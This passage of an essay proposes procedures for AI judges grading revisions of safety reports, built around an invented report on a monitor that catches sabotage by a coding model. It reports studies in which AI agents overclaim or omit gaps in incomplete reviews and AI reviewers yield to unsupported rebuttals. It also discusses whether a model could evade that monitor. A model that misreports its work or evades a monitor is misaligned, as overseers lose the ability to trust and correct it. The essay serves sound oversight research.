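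Researchers have tested versions of several of these steps, but mostly to see whether judges agree with people or make fewer mistakes. No published experiment seems to have tested the whole sequence or measured whether any step reduces admission credit. For claim credit, the closest result is the regrading in *OPD Before RL*, where the average score fell by about half after the judge was told to quote evidence and ignore bare claims. A team could measure whether the procedure reduces admission credit by running the six-version test twice, once with its ordinary judge and once with the procedure.

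### Five weaknesses and two totals

In an invented case, a reviewer finds five weaknesses in the monitor report, and the authors respond to all of them.

| Weakness | Weight | Authors' response | State | Points for discussion | Points for resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test covers only bug fixes | 3 | Results for 100 transcripts from each of the model's four kinds of work, with 99 acts of sabotage caught in each | Fixed | 3 | 3 |
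| Nobody has tested whether the coding model can hide sabotage from the monitor | 3 | "We acknowledge that the model might evade the monitor" | Admitted | 3 | 0 |
| Nobody knows how quickly staff respond to an alarm | 2 | "We will time their responses next month" | Planned for | 2 | 0 |
| The monitor can't read code from contractors | 1 | The conclusion now excludes this code, and the company blocks the model from it | Removed by narrowing the conclusion | 1 | 1 |
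| The report gives no rate of false alarms | 1 | Results for 1,000 harmless transcripts, with 12 false alarms | Fixed | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | | | 10 | 5 |

The report gets full marks from a judge that credits discussion, because its authors have written something about every weakness, but it gets 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 from a judge that credits only resolutions.

The total score alone should not decide whether the report passes. If the pass mark is 7 and the engineers time the staff and find that they respond quickly, the report reaches 7 points and passes, even though nobody knows whether the coding model can evade the monitor, which is the report's only safeguard.

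A pass mark of 80% would stop this report, but the authors could get around it. If they listed ten more weaknesses, each with a weight of 1 and an easy fix, the report would have 17 points out of 20, or 85%. An open critical weakness should therefore block approval whatever the total:

approve only if (every critical weakness is closed) and (the score is at least 7)

The company could close the critical weakness by testing whether the model can evade the monitor, or by limiting the model to work that a person checks line by line. If the head of security accepts the risk instead, the record should show that they approved an open weakness.

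The score measures how much of the list of weaknesses a revision has resolved, so it can compare two versions of one report but not two different reports. A terrible report with only one trivial weakness on its list would get 10 out of 10 after fixing it, so the quality of the list matters at least as much as the grading.

### Rewriting a line of the rubric

Suppose that the rubric for the monitor report contains this line:

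- The report discusses the limits of the test.

The sentence "We acknowledge that this sample is narrow" is enough to earn the points. A version that only a change can satisfy would be:

- For every kind of work that the conclusion covers, the report gives results for at least 100 transcripts, and the monitor caught at least 95% of the sabotage.

The authors can satisfy the new line by running more tests or removing some kinds of work from the conclusion, but not by admitting the weakness, planning a fix or claiming to have made one. The numbers are invented, but choosing them in advance means the judge doesn't have to decide later whether four login changes are enough. The old line can move to the honesty rubric.

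Splitting the new line into one criterion for the number of transcripts and another for the share of sabotage caught would be better still. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give credit when only part of a criterion is met. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divided the question of whether a coding agent had succeeded into three criteria. Each criterion alone gave an accuracy of 75.2% to 76.4%, and using all three together raised it slightly, to 78.3%.

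### Why the list comes first

An AI judge may abandon a valid criticism when someone disputes it. In *When AI reviews science* (2026), an AI reviewer criticised papers, and a program answered with confident rebuttals that contained no new evidence. The reviewer then raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered it for none. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain this, because it would have lowered some scores. The rebuttals disputed the criticisms rather than claiming a fix, but they earned credit without any change to the evidence, much as a false claim of a fix would.

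Listing the criticisms first prevents the judge from dropping one without addressing it, though it doesn't make the judge any firmer. The judge must give each criticism a final status and can't mark it as fixed without quoting a change, so a confident rebuttal with no evidence doesn't count as a fix.

When the authors discuss weaknesses in the report itself rather than in a separate response, a program or a person can remove that discussion from the copy that the judge reads first, while leaving in facts such as the sample size. Afterwards, the judge should add any disclosed weakness that it missed.

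The authors' reply can also be a poor guide to what would fix a weakness. *ActReview* (2026) describes an AI reviewer trained on authors' replies. In a set of difficult cases, its suggestions went further than an incomplete reply 46% of the time and rejected the authors' approach as inadequate 20% of the time. These figures do not measure whether the suggestions were right.

Some common weaknesses, such as a lack of novelty, rarely have a realistic fix. When Vats and colleagues used a language model to sort the criticisms of 500 rejected ICLR papers, it classified 35% of the rejections as due to the idea alone. If no revision could fix a weakness, the list should mark it as unfixable, because asking authors to "address" it only invites more discussion.

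### What the judge needs to see

A judge that is given only the authors' reply can't check whether the report has changed. It also needs a description of the weakness, a statement of what evidence would resolve it, the original and revised versions of the relevant passages and, if possible, the underlying data.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured what happens when a judge lacks such material. One experiment used IFEval, which tests whether models follow requirements such as length, format and keywords. Models wrote 1,080 answers that had to meet 1,664 requirements in total. A judge then reported problems, the models revised their answers, and a program counted how many requirements the new answers met.

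| Feedback before the revision | Requirements met afterwards |
|---|---|
| None, and no revision | 84% |
| Report from a judge that saw only the answer | 70% |
| No report, just an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Report from a judge that also saw the instructions | 88% |
| A program's exact list of unmet requirements | 90% |

Reports from the judge that saw only the answers made the results worse. After receiving them, the models fixed 90 requirements and broke 331, including 185 that the judge had wrongly flagged as unmet. With no report, they fixed 98 and broke 56.

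The instruction to revise is a strong control because the models still had the requirements and could check their own work. The judge that saw the instructions did only about one point better than this control, and Kumar and colleagues do not claim that it beat the control. The experiment is good evidence that uninformed feedback can do harm, but not that informed feedback helps. In later exploratory runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, informed reports improved the answers on IFEval and on tests of arithmetic and question answering, while uninformed reports made the answers worse on all three.

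IFEval also measures revision rather than grading. Another experiment is closer to what a judge of the monitor report has to do. Three judges decided whether claims agreed with a source text, a task where guessing gives 50% accuracy. They scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. In both cases the judges were within two points of each other, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Giving the judge the test results may therefore help more than paying for a better judge.

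A judge missed slightly more errors when the right source was mixed with ten irrelevant documents. When given only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors but raised a few more false alarms. For a long safety case, the relevant passages and data may be enough.

### Telling the judge to confront errors

A judge can read the right evidence and still fail to point out a false statement. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had eight language models write rulings in 120 real U.S. Supreme Court cases. The study altered one side's argument to misstate a procedural fact, such as what the lower court had decided, but left the official record correct.

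The judges identified and rejected the false statement in 9% of rulings when the prompt gave only the role and the task, and in 25% when it also listed a judge's duties. Claude Opus 5 rose from 53% to 84% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 1% to 28%, but two of the models didn't improve.

The duties were fairly general. They included judging arguments by "legal merit and record evidence" but not pointing out errors, so a more direct instruction might work better. The effect also depends on what counts as a correction. It was about the same size with the labels of two human annotators, but it disappeared when a third annotator's labels were used. The third annotator had departed from the written guidelines.

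Few rulings needed the correction to get the fact right, since only 2.9% adopted the false statement. Most gave the correct fact without mentioning the error. A judge of safety reports should also mention the error, because a person who reads "the test covers only bug fixes" may not realise that the authors claimed otherwise. The judge's instructions could require it to quote each claim of a fix and then write whether the evidence supports it.

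### Quoting the change and checking it

Requiring quotations makes it harder for a judge to rely on what it expects to find. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave a model a mathematical proof with one faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. When the model approved it, it often restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change. A model required to copy the step exactly would at least have reproduced the error.

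Kumar and colleagues found that numbering the sentences of a source and requiring the judge to give a citation for every alleged error reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. The judge still found almost as many real errors. The benefit may not carry over to the procedure described here, which asks for evidence of fixes, because the result comes from a single run in which the judge cited evidence for errors.

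A program can check that a judge's quotations appear in the text. Xie and colleagues ran this check on the model that labelled their rulings, and 99.5% of its judgments came with a matching quotation. But a sentence that merely claims a fix, such as "We have addressed this", would also pass. The program should therefore also check that the quoted passage is new, and the judge should explain how the passage meets the condition for closing the weakness.

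Checking for changes is already feasible at scale. *Commitment Checklist* (Chen and Gurevych, 2026) describes a system that extracts authors' promises from their replies to reviewers and searches the final papers for the changes. It classed about 27% of the promises at EMNLP 2024, a language-processing conference, as unfulfilled, a share similar to that at ICLR 2025. Some of the unfulfilled promises were only to discuss limitations.

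The system is too unreliable for its judgments to be treated as final. In a test, three language models' answers matched those of human annotators 74% to 78% of the time, and other people's answers matched the annotators' 73% of the time. The models differed from the annotators about as often as they found a broken promise, so the true share of broken promises could be quite different from the share they found.

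Where a mechanical check exists, it should be able to overrule the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system for improving prompts in which a failed mechanical check blocks a change even if an AI judge has approved it. If the monitor report gives a count of 400 transcripts and the folder contains 380, the weakness should stay open regardless of the judge's opinion. Even if the count is correct, the judge still has to assess whether the transcripts represent the company's work before closing the weakness.

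### Reasons before scores

If the judge has to give a score, it should write its reasons first. A language model writes one word at a time, so a judge that starts with a score may then write reasons to justify it.

Wahi asked a judge to rate the code in 54 directories on a scale of 1 to 5 and compared its ratings with reference scores. When the judge used the same rubric but gave its reasons before the score instead of after it, exact agreement rose from 42.6% to 51.9% and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

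The change raised the number of matching directories by five, from 23 to 28. The 23 came from the worst of five earlier versions of the prompt, and the original version matched 25. Experts scored only 15 of the directories, and a model adjusted to agree with them scored the other 39. The change is worth making because it takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak.

Two of the earlier versions told the judge to cap its score when it found certain serious defects, and neither produced higher agreement than the original prompt. This is a reason to have a program apply the penalty for an unresolved critical weakness instead of asking the judge to do it. The auditor of research packages that called a flaw critical and still gave a middling score had the same problem, as did the paper reviewers that Nguyen and Bagci studied.

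### A separate label for honest admission

Smyth and colleagues show how to judge honesty without mixing it with quality. They asked agents built on twelve models to review large collections of files, some of which contained planted defects. A program recorded which files each agent had opened. An AI judge then compared this record with the agent's final report and gave every incomplete review one of three labels:

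- "Admission" if the agent disclosed that it had not covered everything.
- "Omission" if the agent left the gap unmentioned.
- "Overclaim" if the agent falsely claimed to have read everything.

| Type of review | Number of reviews | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Admission | 152 | 76.8% |
| Omission | 213 | 42.0% |
| Overclaim | 409 | 58.2% |

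Among the incomplete reviews, the most honest ones missed the most defects. Admissions were especially common in proof checking, where defects were hardest to find, so this doesn't mean that honesty makes agents careless. A judge that gave these reviews extra credit for quality would have rewarded the least thorough work. These reviews deserve a high score for honesty and a low score for finding defects.

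The division of labour between the program and the judge is also worth copying. The program established what the agent had done, and the judge only had to interpret what the agent wrote about it. For the monitor report, a program could list the transcripts in the test folder, and the judge could then decide whether the report described them accurately.

### Does this punish candour?

Under the procedure, authors lose the same number of points for an open weakness whether they admit it or the judge finds it. But the judge won't find every weakness, so authors may lose fewer points by staying silent, and they may object that the procedure penalizes them for admitting weaknesses.

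Suppose that an open weakness costs L points, that the judge finds a hidden one with probability p, and that hiding it adds a penalty of H. Disclosure costs L for certain, while hiding costs p(L + H) on average. Disclosure therefore pays when p(L + H) is greater than L, which means:

H > L(1 − p)/p

With L = 3 and p = 0.6, the penalty H must exceed 3 × 0.4/0.6 = 2. If the judge finds 90% of hidden weaknesses, a penalty of 0.34 is enough, but if it finds only 30%, the penalty must exceed 7. Better detection is therefore the most useful protection for honest authors. GPT-5.5 achieved a detection probability of about 0.6 on the astrophysics papers in the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, but other models did far worse.

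The formula assumes that the authors know about the weakness. Authors who overlooked it have hidden nothing and shouldn't be penalized. Reviewers can sometimes prove concealment, for example from an internal test that the report leaves out. If they can prove it in only half of the cases they find, the penalty would have to be twice as large, or more than 4 points in the first example.

Rewarding disclosure reduces the necessary penalty. If disclosure earns R points, H must exceed (L − R)/p − L. With R = 1, that threshold falls from 2 to about 0.33. The reward could be a higher honesty score or a faster review, as long as it doesn't change the soundness score. It must also be smaller than L, or authors would gain by leaving a weakness in place and admitting it.

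Rewarding candour in training may not be enough. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI reported fewer false claims from its o3 model after giving it impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet when Smyth and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.6 models, the models overclaimed or did not mention the gap in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

### Wrongly rejected fixes

A strict procedure will sometimes reject a real fix. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), judges using six handwritten checks passed at least 95.8% of correct reports and caught every planted flaw in the main comparison. With a checklist written by a model, the judges passed at most 4.2% of correct reports. When asked for an overall verdict without a checklist, one judge passed every report that had missed a finding. People should therefore write, or at least review, the conditions for closing a weakness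 and test them on fixes known to be good.

The more checks a protocol requires, the more likely a good fix is to fail at least one, even when each check is reasonable. If a good fix has a 95% chance of passing each check and the checks are independent, it has a 74% chance of passing six and a 54% chance of passing twelve.

Mechanical checks can be wrong too. One of Wahi's rules compared the words in an agent's quotation with those in a reference passage, and rejected correct quotations that left out standard wording. Xie and colleagues avoided part of this problem by allowing a quotation to skip text if each remaining piece was long enough and the pieces were in the right order.

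Authors need a way to appeal. Chen and Gurevych suggest that authors who receive an automatic list of unkept promises should be able to answer "not applicable", "commitment no longer holds" or "possible detection error". A person should review each appeal, and the item should stay open until that person decides. If the item is critical, the system's release has to wait for approval. The delay is acceptable when the alternative is to release the system with an unresolved danger.

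### Which items need a person?

Having the judge label each item several times is a simple way to find disputed items. Smyth and colleagues had their judge label each of 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and all eight labels agreed in 705 cases. At that rate, a set of 200 reports with five weaknesses each would leave about 89 items for people to settle. People should also check a sample of the unanimous verdicts, because a judge can make the same mistake eight times.

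A second AI system is a poor substitute. In another test by Xie and colleagues, one model recommended whether to accept a paper, and the same model in a more senior role made the final decision. With the basic prompt, the decision matched the recommendation in 933 of 944 cases where most of the reviews were generic and contradicted the paper's real outcome.

The reviewer should see the original passages rather than a summary. Xie and colleagues had models write parliamentary reports from witnesses' evidence. For 47% of the claims they cited, the reports left out both limitations the witness had stated. Adding a list of duties to the prompt reduced this to 33%. Human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as leaving out a limitation, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a summary could clearly omit the admission that the reviewer needs to assess.

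People's time will probably be the main expense. Chen and Gurevych estimate that finding and checking all the promises for one EMNLP paper costs less than three cents. Judging every weakness separately, eight times each, would cost more, and rerunning experiments could cost far more. A team can save money by doing the mechanical checks first, as Wahi's system does, so that a report with a missing file or a wrong total is returned before an AI judge or a person reviews it.
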